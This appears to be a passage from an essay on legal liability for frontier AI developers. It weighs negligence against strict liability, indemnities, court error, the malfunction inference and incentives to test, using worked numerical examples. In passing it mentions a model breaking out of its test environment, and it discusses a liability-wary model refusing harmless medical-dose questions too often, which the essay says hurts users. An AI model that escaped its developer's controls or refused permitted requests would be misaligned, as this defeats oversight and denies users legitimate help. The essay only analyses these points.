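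The results depend on the strong assumptions that there is one manufacturer, that it competes in a perfect market, and that a human operator has some control over the robot. If the robot is fully autonomous and has no operator, the rule becomes strict liability for the manufacturer with a contributory negligence defence against victims. Victims may still be too active, because pedestrians pay no fee. The paper calls its claims theoretical conjectures, since no legal system has used the rule.

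Perfect competition is the weakest assumption for frontier AI. At the best level of research in the formula, expected damages equal r, the research budget. A developer that charged only for expected damages would therefore recover half its combined spending on research and damages, and would need other income to pay for the research. Developers with very large fixed costs usually need some market power to survive. *Which Liability Laws for Artificial Intelligence?* (Langlais and Li, 2024) models a monopolist whose robots switch between autonomous and human-driven modes. Every combination of negligence and strict liability leads the monopolist and users to take efficient care, but the monopolist may spend too much or too little on research under any of them. Market power thus undermines the claim that the rule produces the right amount of research, but not that it encourages care.

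### From robots to general-purpose models

The rule fits a closed model that businesses use through an API fairly well, because the developer can charge by the query and keep logs that show whether a customer was careless. After an open release the developer can do neither, but it would still pay for accidents that happened without anyone being careless. That liability would give it a reason to do more research before release, or not to publish the weights at all.

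Carelessness is also harder to identify when the operator is using a general-purpose model. Guerra and colleagues' examples of careless operation include using a medical robot on the wrong patient and sailing an automated vessel in prohibitive weather. A robot built for one job has a recognisable range of proper uses, but people use a chatbot for legal research, homework, company and many other things. A developer could respond with terms of use that forbid anything risky, and then blame the operator for almost every accident. The rule would work only if courts judged the operator's conduct independently of those terms.

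Deliberate misuse is a more serious gap. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the criminal is the operator at fault, so the rule as written makes the criminal pay rather than the developer. Manufacturer residual liability therefore gives developers little reason to spend money on preventing misuse, which is one of the main dangers of frontier models. Hay and Spier's *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* analyses a different rule with a similar name, "residual-manufacturer liability", which makes the manufacturer pay whatever part of the damages a liable user can't afford. This rule would cover the hospital case, since few criminals could pay the full damages.

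That rule can distort sales when the customers most willing to pay are also the most or least likely to cause harm. A single price has to cover the average shortfall in damages. If the keenest buyers are the most dangerous, that average is more than the harm a safer, less keen buyer would cause, and some safer buyers will be priced out. A developer could reduce this problem by checking who its customers are and charging or restricting them accordingly. Hay and Spier find that when users can pay for all the harm they cause, making users liable is more efficient than making the manufacturer liable.

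### Fees, indemnities and the party the law names

Developers and the businesses that deploy their models can move liability between themselves by contract. In an indemnity, one party promises to reimburse the other for damages it has to pay. Usage fees can shift the expected cost of damages in advance. These arrangements don't bind an injured bystander, who can still sue whoever the law makes liable, but they determine who finally pays.

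Suppose the fifth block is worth $25 million to the business and the harm falls on bystanders. If the business is strictly liable, it spends $3 million on safeguards, expects to pay $10 million in damages, and will pay up to $12 million for the agent. The developer needs $10 million to cover its care. If the developer is strictly liable, it can require the safeguards in the contract. It then needs $20 million to cover its care and the expected damages, and the business will pay up to $22 million. In both cases the deal goes ahead with the same safeguards and the same joint gain of $2 million. Only the fee changes, rising by the $10 million of expected damages when the developer is liable.

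An indemnity would have the same effect. If the developer is liable but the business has promised to reimburse it, the business buys the safeguards in its own interest and the fee falls back to between $10 million and $12 million. Li and colleagues point out that, in general, parties who are well informed and can bargain without cost will allocate a risk efficiently. Which of them the law holds liable then has no effect on safety.

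The choice matters when one of these conditions fails. A small deployer may promise an indemnity it could never pay, leaving the developer with less protection than the contract suggests. If the law made only that deployer liable, the victim would go unpaid and the developer would have less reason to make the model safe. There may also be no real bargain, because people who download open weights pay no fee and small firms usually accept the developer's standard terms. The law may forbid the transfer, as some model bills would by voiding indemnities. Competition among deployers also affects how much of a fee they can pass on to their own customers.

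Information is probably the most important condition for AI. Suppose the law makes only the business liable, and the business can't tell a carefully tested model from a careless one. It won't pay more for the tested model, so the developer has no financial reason to spend $10 million on preventing $30 million of harm. If the law makes the developer liable instead, the developer can meter the business's use and inspect its logs. Guerra and colleagues conclude that incentives pass down the chain more easily than up it, because use is easier to measure than safety. This supports making the developer liable, and is a reason to worry about complete indemnities. If the business reimburses the developer for all damages, the developer's incentive to test again depends on whether customers can recognise a safe model.

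Li and colleagues reach a similar allocation, with strict liability for developers and fault liability for most operators. They would make operators strictly liable only for extremely hazardous uses, since strict liability for ordinary uses would discourage useful activity without preventing much harm. But they would limit developers' strict liability to risks that were predictable given the state of the art. Manufacturer residual liability also covers new and unforeseen situations, to encourage research into them. If a model caused harm that nobody could have predicted, its developer could therefore be liable under manufacturer residual liability but not strictly liable under Li and colleagues' proposal.

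### AI harms that are close to unilateral

An accident is close to unilateral, and can count as such, when none of the precautions the victim could have taken was worth its cost. Shavell gives the example of a surgeon who performs the wrong operation on an unconscious patient. The patient could have hired a second surgeon to watch, but the cost would have been too high for the risk.

By this test, the clearest cases are a chatbot that invents a criminal record for a stranger and a pathogen engineered with a model's help. Few people would think it worthwhile to wear masks all year in case of an engineered pandemic. Cyberattacks are more mixed. A household can do little about an attack on the power grid, but the utility can update its software and isolate its control systems. Even a model that breaks out of its developer's test environment may get into another company's database only because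 that company's security was weak.

At the other end of the range, a person can easily check the output. A lawyer can look up the cases a chatbot cites before filing a brief, which may cost far less than any improvement the developer could make. Children who use companion chatbots are closer to the unilateral cases, because a court could not reasonably expect a twelve-year-old to take the precautions it expects of a law firm.

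A contributory negligence defence matters most for everyday commercial harm and least for the catastrophes that worry supporters of strict liability. Pandemic victims, for example, have few worthwhile precautions to take, so making the developer strictly liable wouldn't make them less careful. It could reduce the care taken by parties between the developer and the victims, such as a laboratory that gives an agent control of its equipment without supervising it. These parties need to be liable for their own negligence even if the developer is strictly liable for the rest of the harm.

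## When courts misjudge reasonable care

For frontier AI, courts may not set due care at the efficient level, and developers may not know in advance what level courts will require. The comparison of negligence and strict liability has so far assumed that neither problem arises. A developer has to guess how a jury will judge its safety spending years later, and that guess affects how much it spends.

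### Why due care is hard to fix for AI

Reasonable care works well as a standard when people broadly agree on what careful behaviour looks like. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, points out that software engineers never reached such agreement. They still divide into camps, and there is little evidence that any camp's methods are safer than the others'. Standards for AI are even newer. The risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology lists broad principles such as safety, fairness and resilience, but leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to "human judgment" and notes a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods". This makes the Hand formula hard to apply, because a jury can't weigh a precaution without some idea of how much harm it would have prevented.

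Industry practice also changes quickly. In Choi's account, a reasonable AI engineer must know the commonly used techniques but need not adopt research that is not yet well established. Whether a developer took reasonable care may therefore depend on the month it released the model. Ramakrishnan notes that several developers now monitor conversations for signs of mental distress. A jury would have to decide, knowing that someone had died, whether leaving out such monitoring was already careless when the model was released.

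Courts also have few firms to compare a developer with. A court judging a driver can draw on the habits of millions of others, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, and most of the people who know how they do it work or have worked for them. Ramakrishnan adds that the independent groups that test models depend on the companies for access, so an injured person may struggle to find an expert willing to testify.

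The lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long use of ChatGPT, shows how hard it is to judge reasonable care. His family alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch a model a day before Google's. OpenAI replies that it tested thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, and that the model passed. Even if the jury knew which tests OpenAI ran, it would have to decide how much testing was enough, with little to guide it.

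Choi does see some grounds for optimism. Commercial developers are few and all use similar methods, so they may yet converge on standard practices.

### How uncertainty changes safety spending

Richard Craswell and John Calfee worked out how a firm behaves when it can't predict what standard of care a court will apply, first in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984) and again in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). Their working paper *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985) sets out the mathematics.

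In their model the firm knows only how likely each possible standard is. A careless firm may escape liability, so it expects to pay for only part of the harm that better precautions would prevent, which is a reason to take too little care. But more care also makes the court less likely to find the firm liable, and a firm that isn't liable pays for none of the remaining harm. That gives the firm a reason to take too much care.

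The deployment example shows both effects. Suppose the developer can take extra care instead of ordinary care, raising its cost from $10 million to $13 million a block and lowering the expected harm from $20 million to $18 million. Extra care isn't worth it, because it costs $3 million more and prevents only $2 million of harm.

Suppose courts disagree about how much care is reasonable, but are less likely to hold a developer liable the more care it takes. They hold developers that take no care liable 90 percent of the time, those that take ordinary care 30 percent of the time, and those that take extra care never. Alternatively, suppose courts can't tell careful developers from careless ones and hold all developers liable 30 percent of the time.

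| Care ($m per block) | Cost of care | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer pays if courts respond to care | Developer pays if courts can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 50 | 45 | 15 |
| Ordinary | 10 | 20 | 30 | 16 | 16 |
| Extra | 13 | 18 | 31 | 13 | 18.4 |

A developer buys the extra care when its liability depends on how much care it took, since paying $13 million for certain is better than paying $10 million and expecting another $6 million in damages. It takes no care if courts can't tell how much it took.

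In this example, excessive care wastes $1 million a block and carelessness loses $20 million, but the waste from excessive care can be larger. A developer can also lower its risk of liability by making the model refuse more questions. Ramakrishnan gives the example of questions about safe doses of a common medicine, which a nervous developer might make the model refuse far too often, hurting users.

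A simple condition determines which effect wins. At the efficient level of care, a little more care costs exactly as much as the harm it prevents. Call that amount R, the harm that remains H, the chance of liability q, and the fall in that chance from the additional care d. The developer pays R for the additional care and saves q × R because there is less harm to pay for, plus d × H because it is less likely to pay. It therefore goes beyond efficient care if:

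d × H > (1 − q) × R

A large residual harm (H) pushes developers towards too much care, while courts that scarcely distinguish one level of care from another (a small d) push them towards too little. Schwartz's (1998) survey of this literature, *Legal Error*, concludes that too much care is the usual result unless opinions among judges and juries vary a great deal. Frontier AI may combine a large residual harm with very wide variation in those opinions, so we can't tell from the model alone whether developers will take too much care or too little.

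The cost of going to court strengthens the incentive to take excessive care. Victims sue only if they expect to recover more than the lawsuit costs, so a developer that makes its conduct look safe enough may deter them from suing. But in other models Schwartz describes, a firm can only comply or not comply. Punishing firms that comply and sparing firms that don't then both weaken compliance, because each makes breaking the rule relatively more attractive. A developer deciding whether to delay a launch for one particular test faces a similar choice.

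Schwartz found no evidence on how often courts err or how injurers respond. Laboratory experiments have tested the predictions on volunteers, but not on companies.

### The jump at the due-care line

When courts are known to require ordinary care, a developer that meets that standard owes nothing, but one that falls just short owes damages for all the expected harm, about $20 million in each block. Nearly all of that harm would have happened even with ordinary care.

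The jump in liability makes it attractive for developers to stay safely above an uncertain standard of care. It also leads them to follow a court's standard even when it is mistaken. If every court wrongly demanded extra care, the developer would spend $13 million to provide it, because ordinary care would cost $10 million plus $20 million in damages.

The legal scholars Mark Grady and Marcel Kahan objected that negligent people should owe damages only for the harm their negligence added. Schwartz illustrates this with an example from Kahan's 1989 article. Suppose the best fence for a cricket ground is ten feet high, but courts mistakenly require eleven. If the club builds a ten-foot fence and a ball flies over at fifteen feet and hits someone, the missing foot made no difference, so the club shouldn't have to pay. It should owe damages only for injuries from balls that pass between ten and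 eleven feet. Because ten feet is the best height, paying for those injuries costs less than building the extra foot, so the club keeps the ten-foot fence.

The developer would also stay with ordinary care, even if every court wrongly demanded extra care. Ordinary care would cost it $10 million plus the $2 million of harm that extra care would have prevented, which is less than the $13 million cost of extra care. Calfee and Craswell's own paper finds that uncertainty never leads to excessive care when damages cover only the added harm. The two sides disagree mainly about which measure of damages courts use.

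Limiting damages in this way doesn't help if courts can't tell careful developers from careless ones. A developer that took no care would add $30 million of harm and pay for it 30 percent of the time, so it would expect to pay $9 million, less than the $10 million cost of care.

Schwartz finds Grady and Kahan's argument persuasive in principle, because a breach has to cause the injury. But he suspects that courts limit liability to the harm the breach added only when they can separate it from the rest. They can do so when a ball flies over a fence that was built too low. When a speeding car hits a pedestrian, nobody knows whether it would still have done so at the legal speed, and courts often ignore the question and award full damages.

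Causation will be easier to prove in some AI cases than in others. If the developer left out a filter that its competitors use, an expert could run the logged conversation through such a filter and see whether it would have stopped the harmful answer. If the developer's fault was testing for one month instead of three, it is much harder to say what the other two months would have revealed. Weil treats this difficulty as a reason for strict liability, since a plaintiff who can't show what better testing would have changed may lose a negligence case. Ramakrishnan replies that courts relax the proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In lawsuits over missing warnings, for example, many courts presume that the victim would have heeded the warning.

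The formal models reveal a drawback to this reply. A court that relaxes the proof makes the developer pay for harm that due care might not have prevented, which restores the jump in liability and the incentive to take too much care. But insisting on full proof creates a different problem, because the victim normally has to show that the breach more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose a missing filter would have stopped 40 percent of the attacks carried out with a model's help. Each victim can show only a 40 percent chance that the filter would have saved them, so all of them lose, and the developer can leave the filter out without paying damages. Precautions that help a good deal but stop fewer than half of the accidents may be common in AI, so some relaxation is probably worth the excessive care it encourages.

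### Mistakes about damages

Under strict liability, courts don't have to decide what counts as due care, but they can still misjudge the size of the harm. Errors that cancel out on average don't affect a developer that considers only its expected costs. Systematic errors do, but they have to be fairly large to change its level of care. If courts awarded only half the true harm, the developer would pay $25 million a block with no care, $20 million with ordinary care and $22 million with extra care, so it would still choose ordinary care. That choice would stay the same as long as awards were between one-third and one and a half times the true harm.

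Deployment is more sensitive to errors in damage awards. If courts award half the true harm, each block costs the developer $20 million, so it deploys five blocks when four would be best. If courts award 40 percent too much, each block costs $38 million and the developer deploys only three.

Under negligence with a known standard, errors in awards affect care even less. The developer spends $10 million on care to avoid liability for $50 million of harm, so it would save money by being careless only if awards fell below a fifth of the true harm. But a court applying negligence also has to estimate the harm at several levels of care to determine which level was required.

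Whether negligence or strict liability copes better with court error depends on what courts judge well. Courts routinely value broken bones and lost earnings, but they have almost no practice in judging how long a company should test a language model. This favours strict liability for ordinary physical injuries. The advantage is smaller when losses are hard to value, such as severe distress, or when the court has to judge the customer's care.

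### Custom, professional standards and safe harbours

A clearer standard would remove much of the problem, and developers would gain from it. A developer that knew ordinary care was enough would pay $10 million a block. Its best choice costs $13 million when courts disagree but respond to care, and $15 million when courts can't tell how much care it took. It would therefore prefer a definite requirement costing $12 million to either. Baker and Raskolnikov reach a similar general result in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, and use it to explain why large, well-advised corporations will accept less favourable rules as long as the rules are clear. A developer's support for a definite standard is therefore weak evidence that the standard is lax.

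Industry custom is the easiest benchmark for courts to use. Courts already count departures from it heavily against a defendant, but Choi notes that following it is no defence if the whole industry takes too few precautions. This matters more when the industry consists of a handful of companies, because the defendants' own practices then make up most of the custom. Each company may also hesitate to introduce an expensive precaution, because a court could later expect the company to take it in every product.

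Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider a stricter benchmark for catastrophes. A developer that wrongfully caused one would owe penalties or additional damages if it had not taken a specific precaution that at least one comparable developer took and that might have prevented the disaster. Its officers and directors could also be personally liable. This would tie the standard to the most careful company, and developers could learn what was expected of them from their competitors' disclosed practices. The drawback is that the most careful company may be spending too much. If one developer bought the extra care in the example, the others would feel pressure to spend $3 million a block to prevent $2 million of harm. That excess would be a modest cost if the rule applied only to catastrophes.

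Choi thinks a better model may be the professional standard that courts apply to doctors. A doctor is negligent only if the treatment departs from established custom, and following a minority school of thought within the profession is enough to meet the standard. Choi argues that this suits a field in which experts disagree and methods change quickly. Practices that nearly everyone rejects would still count as negligent, and he wants someone to compile a list of them, as the Federal Trade Commission and others have begun to do for cybersecurity.

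The professional standard would protect developers that take ordinary care, which would reduce their incentive to overspend on precautions. It would do less to deter carelessness. Medicine has many thousands of practitioners, most of whom gain nothing from defending a colleague's shortcut, but a school of thought in frontier AI might consist of a single company. A developer that released models after a week of testing could call this its method, and only a consensus among its rivals could refute that claim.

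A compliance safe harbour would make following an official standard automatic proof of reasonable care. Under Choi's account of existing law, compliance is only persuasive evidence. If the required precautions matched ordinary care, the developer would take exactly that level of care, because it would pay $10 million that way and owe $50 million if it took no care and lost its protection.

A safe harbour has a weakness, which is that its list of precautions goes out of date. Suppose that a year later someone discovers a precaution that costs $2 million a block and cuts the remaining harm from $20 million to $12 million. A strictly liable developer would adopt it at once to save $8 million in damages. A developer facing ordinary negligence would have to adopt it once courts expected it. A developer inside the safe harbour has no reason to adopt it until the legislature or regulator changes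 the list, and no reason to look for dangers that the list leaves out. Safe harbours therefore work better for risks that developers already understand, such as theft of model weights by familiar methods, than for the new risks that make frontier AI controversial.

### Inferring carelessness from a malfunction

All these remedies concern the standard itself, but proving that a developer fell below it can also be costly. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, writing about highly automated vehicles, predicted that disputes about fault would turn into "needlessly contentious and costly" disputes about obscure engineering failures.

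Ramakrishnan considers the concern about AI's opacity overblown. Courts in negligence cases about the design of ordinary cars look at the manufacturer's policies, its release decisions and the model line's fatality rate, and they can do the same for self-driving cars. When an employer is accused of supervising its staff carelessly, the court looks at training and accident rates and doesn't need to explain what went on in the employee's brain. Abraham himself, writing later with Catherine Sharkey, similarly argues that an objective standard of reasonable conduct can often avoid the problem of opacity, since it doesn't depend on how the system reached its decision.

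Accident rates are a good answer to the problem of opacity but a less complete one to the cost of proving fault, because they are useful only when there is something to compare them with. Cars have decades of accident statistics per mile driven, but nobody has a comparable figure for how often a carefully tested chatbot encourages a suicide.

For the most shocking cases, Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction inference, which would let a jury infer carelessness from an egregious failure without further proof of what the developer did wrong. His examples are a chatbot that encourages a child to kill himself and one that confirms a psychotic man's delusion that his mother is plotting against him, after which the man kills her. He thinks most plaintiffs in such cases could probably prove negligence eventually, but that the expense and uncertainty lower their settlements and may deter some from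 suing.

The inference adapts *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine under which a jury may infer negligence from the kind of accident that ordinarily happens because someone was negligent. Ramakrishnan suggests defining a malfunction in one of two main ways, either as behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, or as behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation. A stronger version of the inference would require the developer to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

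In the example where courts can't tell careful developers from careless ones, the inference helps even if it doesn't improve their judgment. If it raised the chance of liability from 30 to 50 percent at every level of care, the developer would face the same expected costs as under strict liability with awards at half the true harm, and would switch from no care to ordinary care. But if courts already find careful developers liable less often, making them more likely to fault ordinary care would only strengthen the incentive to overspend on care.

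Ramakrishnan calls an egregious malfunction a powerful, though not conclusive, sign of negligence. Its strength as evidence depends on how many developers are careful and how much care reduces such failures. Suppose nine in ten developers take ordinary care, all deploy equally widely, and care cuts the harm from these failures from $50 million to $20 million for the same amount of use. Careful developers would then cause $180 million of harm for every $50 million that careless ones cause, so inferring carelessness would be wrong in 78 percent of cases, weighted by harm. If care cut the harm to $1 million, it would be wrong in only 15 percent. The inference is therefore sound for failures that careful developers almost never have, but for failures that good testing only makes less frequent, relying on it amounts to a form of strict liability. No public data show which kind of failure the chatbot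 deaths involved.

Ramakrishnan's malfunction inference would make liability more likely for shocking failures. He also proposes a way to make it less likely for developers who took ordinary care. When a lawsuit threatens a useful ability, such as giving medical information or finding flaws in software, he suggests that judges should often dismiss it early, by ruling that the developer owed no duty or that no reasonable jury could find a breach. This works only if judges can sort the cases correctly before seeing most of the evidence. Neither remedy fits a chatbot that gives a plausible but wrong diagnosis, because it hasn't malfunctioned in his sense, yet its developer may still have tested it badly. The patient's family would then have to prove the breach in the ordinary way.

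## Incentives to investigate unknown risks

The developer in the deployment example knows how much harm its model will cause at each level of care, but real developers have to find out. The prospect of a lawsuit affects how long they test, which dangers they look for and whether they keep a written record of the results. Under some versions of negligence, a developer that considers only its own costs does best by not investigating risks.

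### When a developer will pay for a test

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a new model has a flaw that would cause $50 million of harm. A test costing $2 million would reveal the flaw, and a fix costing $10 million would remove it. A developer that tests spends $2 million for certain and $10 million one time in five, or $4 million on average. Without the test, the expected harm is $10 million, and fixing the model blindly would also cost $10 million. The test therefore saves society $6 million. (These figures are invented too.)

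Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, examined whether the law would lead injurers to acquire such information. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, report his finding that strict liability leads injurers to acquire the best amount of information and then take the best level of care. Negligence may or may not do so, depending on details of the rule such as whether the court considers the injurer's decision to become informed as well as its care.

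| Rule | Developer's cost if it tests ($m) | Developer's cost if it doesn't ($m) | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 4 | 10 | Yes |
| Negligence, judged by what it knew | 4 | 0 | No |
| Negligence, judged by what it should have known | 4 | 10 | Yes |

A strictly liable developer pays for all the harm, so it makes the same comparison as society and runs the test.

If the court applies negligence and considers only what the developer knew at release, a developer that skipped the test owes nothing. It knew only of a one-in-five chance of $50 million in harm, and the fix would have cost as much as the harm it could be expected to prevent, so the Hand formula didn't require it. If the developer had run the test and found the flaw, it would have had to fix the flaw or pay $50 million. Testing would therefore cost the developer $4 million more on average than not testing.

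If the court asks what the developer should have known, it applies the Hand formula to the decision to test. The test costs $2 million and gives the developer a 20 percent chance of being able to avoid $50 million of harm by spending $10 million. That chance is worth $8 million, or 20 percent of the $40 million net saving. Because this exceeds the cost of the test, skipping it is a breach, so the developer tests to avoid liability.

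American courts often ask what the defendant should have known, as the Pennsylvania court did in *Lance*. But on Choi's account of negligence, the answer depends largely on which tests careful firms already run. If no accepted test covers a danger, what the developer should have known is close to what it did know, and the developer again benefits from remaining ignorant. Many of the dangers that worry people about frontier models have no accepted test.

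Insurance can also discourage developers from testing for risks, even under strict liability. Suppose the test is free but the fix costs $45 million. An insured developer that doesn't test pays a fair premium of $10 million. One that tests first has a one-in-five chance of paying $45 million and otherwise pays nothing, for an average of $9 million. Testing is cheaper on average, but a risk-averse firm may prefer the certain $10 million. Bajtelsmit and Thistle call the risk of a bad test result classification risk, and show that it can give information a negative value for the injurer. They assume that injurers dislike risk, which is less plausible for a large company than for a doctor. The effect also disappears if information saves enough money, as it does when the fix costs $10 million.

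### Hindsight liability

For some dangers, no test exists at the time of release. Suppose a developer could create a test for the flaw in the example by spending $3 million on research. A strictly liable developer would fund the research, because research, testing and fixing cost $7 million on average and the flaw would otherwise cost it $10 million. A developer judged by what it should have known would not fund it, because courts rarely blame a firm for failing to invent a test.

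Hindsight liability closes this gap by judging the developer according to what people know at the time of the trial. The court asks whether the model should have had the fix, even if nobody could have known that earlier. European product liability law, by contrast, generally allows an exemption for defects that nobody could have discovered when the product went on sale, although German environmental law makes firms strictly liable even for such development risks. Li, Faure and Havu's proposal to limit developers' strict liability to predictable risks would also remove the reason to fund the $3 million project.

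The incentive works only if the developer suspects a flaw. If it puts the chance of the flaw at 1 percent instead of 20, it expects to pay $500,000 and won't spend $3 million on research. Making it pay $50 million afterwards compensates the victims but comes too late to change the release. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite the economist Louis Kaplow's point that information can be valuable only to someone who has it before deciding. *Optimal Liability When the Injurer's Information About the Victim's Loss is Imperfect* (1987) finds that when injurers don't know the size of the loss in advance, the best level of damages generally differs from the loss.

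Frontier developers can't list the abilities that their tests have missed, but they know from experience that there will be some. This knowledge justifies spending on broad searches, such as hiring outsiders to attack the model, though it doesn't help much in deciding where to search.

Negligence applied with hindsight can also lead to too much testing. Suppose the fix reduces the harm only from $50 million to $15 million. Testing then saves society $5 million before counting the cost of the test. But a developer that finds and fixes the flaw has taken due care and doesn't pay for the remaining $15 million, so testing saves it $8 million. It would therefore pay $7 million for a test worth only $5 million to society. Kaplow and Shavell showed more generally in 1992 that negligence can give injurers too much reason to acquire information, because those who meet the standard avoid liability.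 Strict liability doesn't have this problem, since the developer pays for the remaining harm as well. For risks as poorly understood as those of frontier AI, a little too much testing seems less worrying than too little.

### Research into safer methods

Developers can also look for better precautions. Suppose research could produce the precaution from the safe-harbour example, which costs $2 million a block and cuts the remaining harm from $20 million to $12 million.

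A strictly liable developer would save $6 million on each of its four blocks, and a fifth block would become barely profitable. The developer would therefore pay up to $25 million for the research, which is also the discovery's value to society under that rule. A developer facing negligence already pays nothing for the remaining harm. Once courts learn of the precaution, they will require it, which will raise the developer's costs by $12 million over its six blocks. The developer would therefore prefer that the discovery not be made, even though it would benefit society by $36 million.

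Negligence rewards research that makes due care cheaper. A method that provided the same safety at $7 million a block instead of $10 million would save this developer $18 million. Strict liability rewards such research too, but it also rewards research that reduces the harm that remains when the developer takes due care.

Several things weaken the contrast between negligence and strict liability. Under negligence, a rival may discover the precaution anyway, so a firm that refuses to do the research only delays the higher standard. A firm that can patent or license its discovery may even welcome a standard that forces competitors to buy it. Under strict liability, a developer may still do too little research, because safety findings are easy to copy and a developer that can't charge for them gets only part of their value. Langlais and Li find that an AI monopolist could invest too much or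 too little in research under either rule. In their model, research reaches the best level only if courts apply strict liability to both the monopolist and its users, a regulator sets output, and the monopolist charges each customer the most that customer would pay, and the AI industry is unlikely to meet these conditions.

### Test records as evidence

The economic models described so far assume that only the developer learns from a test. In a lawsuit, however, the plaintiff can usually demand the results. Ramakrishnan argues that this changes the incentive to test, because test records can help a plaintiff prove that the AI model caused the injury and that the company knew of the danger. That knowledge can lead to punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation as punishment. He draws on Wendy Wagner's 1997 article about toxic chemicals, *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic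 Products*, which argues that the rules on proving causation give manufacturers perverse incentives.

Suppose the developer uses the fix that leaves $15 million of harm, and victims without test records can prove causation only 60 percent of the time. If the developer tests, its records let victims prove causation every time.

| Rule | Developer's cost if it tests ($m) | Developer's cost if it doesn't ($m) |
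|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, if records didn't help victims | 5.8 | 6 |
| Strict liability, records prove causation | 7 | 6 |
| Negligence, judged by what it should have known | 4 | 6 |

A strictly liable developer would have just enough incentive to test if the test records were useless to victims. When victims can use the records, it doesn't test, because it would then have to pay for all the remaining harm. Under negligence, a developer that has tested and fixed the flaw owes nothing for the remaining harm, so the records can't increase its liability. They may even help, since they are its best proof of reasonable care.

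In this example, Ramakrishnan is right that strict liability makes the evidence problem worse. The conclusion depends on how often victims can prove causation without the records. If they succeed more than 70 percent of the time, the developer tests under both rules, and if they succeed less than 40 percent, it tests under neither. The conclusion also assumes that courts ask what the developer should have known. If they ask only what it knew, negligence is the worse rule, as it was at the start.

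Under either negligence or strict liability, a company's internal records can expose it to punitive damages. A company may release a model with a known flaw when fixing the flaw would cost more than the harm it is likely to cause. This isn't negligent under the Hand formula, but a jury may see an internal memo recording the decision as evidence of indifference. A legislature could abolish punitive damages, but Ramakrishnan sees a serious drawback in this because compensation alone can leave companies with too little reason to take care.

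His most specific example is the choice between publishing a model's weights and offering the model through an interface that logs use. If a criminal carries out a cyberattack with downloaded weights, the victims will often be unable to show which model the criminal used. A closed model's logs might show this. A developer can therefore make claims against it harder to prove by publishing the weights, which is the riskier form of release.

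Suppose closed release causes $20 million of harm and victims can trace 90 percent of it to the developer, while open release causes $40 million and victims can trace 30 percent. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $18 million for closed release and $12 million for open release, so it publishes the weights. Under negligence, it pays nothing for closed release if that is the careful choice, and $12 million for open release if courts call it careless, so it keeps the weights private.

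A strictly liable developer still pays for the extra harm whenever victims can trace it, and in the example it would keep the weights closed if they could trace more than 45 percent. Ramakrishnan therefore goes too far in writing that strict liability offers no counterweight at all. Negligence helps only if courts are willing to call open release careless, and they may hesitate because publishing weights has benefits. If they accept open release as reasonable, a developer under negligence pays nothing, whether or not victims can trace the harm.

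### What lawsuits reveal to everyone else

Negligence suits also produce information for people outside the case. A plaintiff who must prove carelessness has to investigate what the company did, including its tests, its internal arguments and the risks it accepted. In *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* (2022), Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira use this to argue for negligence. As Ramakrishnan summarises it, negligence is better than strict liability at exposing dangerous corporate behaviour and damaging the reputations of the companies responsible. A strict liability plaintiff only has to show that the product caused the harm, and so has less reason to investigate. Ramakrishnan also cites a 2016 study of car recalls by Conor Dwyer Reynolds, which found that private litigators' investigations had directly helped to start some of them.

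Other developers can also learn from a judgment that a danger exists, whether the finding is of strict liability or negligence. If the finding is of negligence, they also learn which precaution the court thought worth taking, which they would otherwise have to work out at their own expense. Such findings are valuable in an industry where no single firm gains much from researching standards for everyone.

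Ramakrishnan doesn't think this is a good enough reason to reject his malfunction inference, which would let some plaintiffs win without investigating. He thinks it is arguably wrong to make an injured person with a strong claim bear extra cost and uncertainty for the public's benefit. He also expects plaintiffs to keep investigating, because juries award more when the defendant's conduct looks worse, and he points to the detailed allegations about rushed testing in the first chatbot suits. But those plaintiffs had no assurance that a court would excuse them from proving fault, so their diligence is weak evidence of what plaintiffs would do if they were excused.

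The public benefit is also smaller than the theory suggests if companies settle before trial on confidential terms. The prospect of having records exposed also makes companies reluctant to create them. Jacob and Shapira's argument concerns what lawsuits extract from companies' files, while Wagner's concerns what companies decide to put in them. Lawsuits could be effective at extracting records and still reveal little if companies had recorded little.

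### Requiring developers to look

A regulator could order the test. Even a court that considered only what the developer knew would then give it the right incentive, since a developer that has found the flaw would rather spend $10 million on the fix than owe $50 million. US federal agencies already have such powers over some other industries. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, can require chemical companies to test their products and keep records. Ramakrishnan thinks AI developers have stronger reasons than these companies to avoid testing because they aren't subject to a comparable regime.

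A regulator that requires tests has to know which ones to order, and this is hardest for risks that nobody has identified. Weil argues that prescriptive rules in general give companies reason to comply but little reason to do more, whereas liability rewards them for dealing with dangers the regulator never thought of. Required tests can also become a formality. *Catastrophic Liability* cites Juraku and Sugawara's finding that the governance of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Serious problems persisted while the formal procedures were followed.

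That paper proposes thorough safety documentation and argues that it would reduce developers' exposure to lawsuits. It relies partly on Decker and Rauhut's work on nuclear security, which consulted judges, lawyers and insurers, and on the example of aviation, where software makers must document their work throughout development and submit it to outside checks. Ramakrishnan expects documentation to increase exposure. Both can be right, because records protect a developer that found a flaw and fixed it but hurt one that found a flaw and released the model anyway. But a developer has to decide whether to keep records before it knows what it will find.

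Offering a reward could change that decision. *Catastrophic Liability* suggests capping the liability of developers certified by a federal body, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the liability of American nuclear operators. But a cap weakens the incentive to look for anything the certificate doesn't cover. With a $15 million cap, a developer would expect to pay $3 million in damages for the original flaw, so it would not spend $4 million on finding and fixing it.

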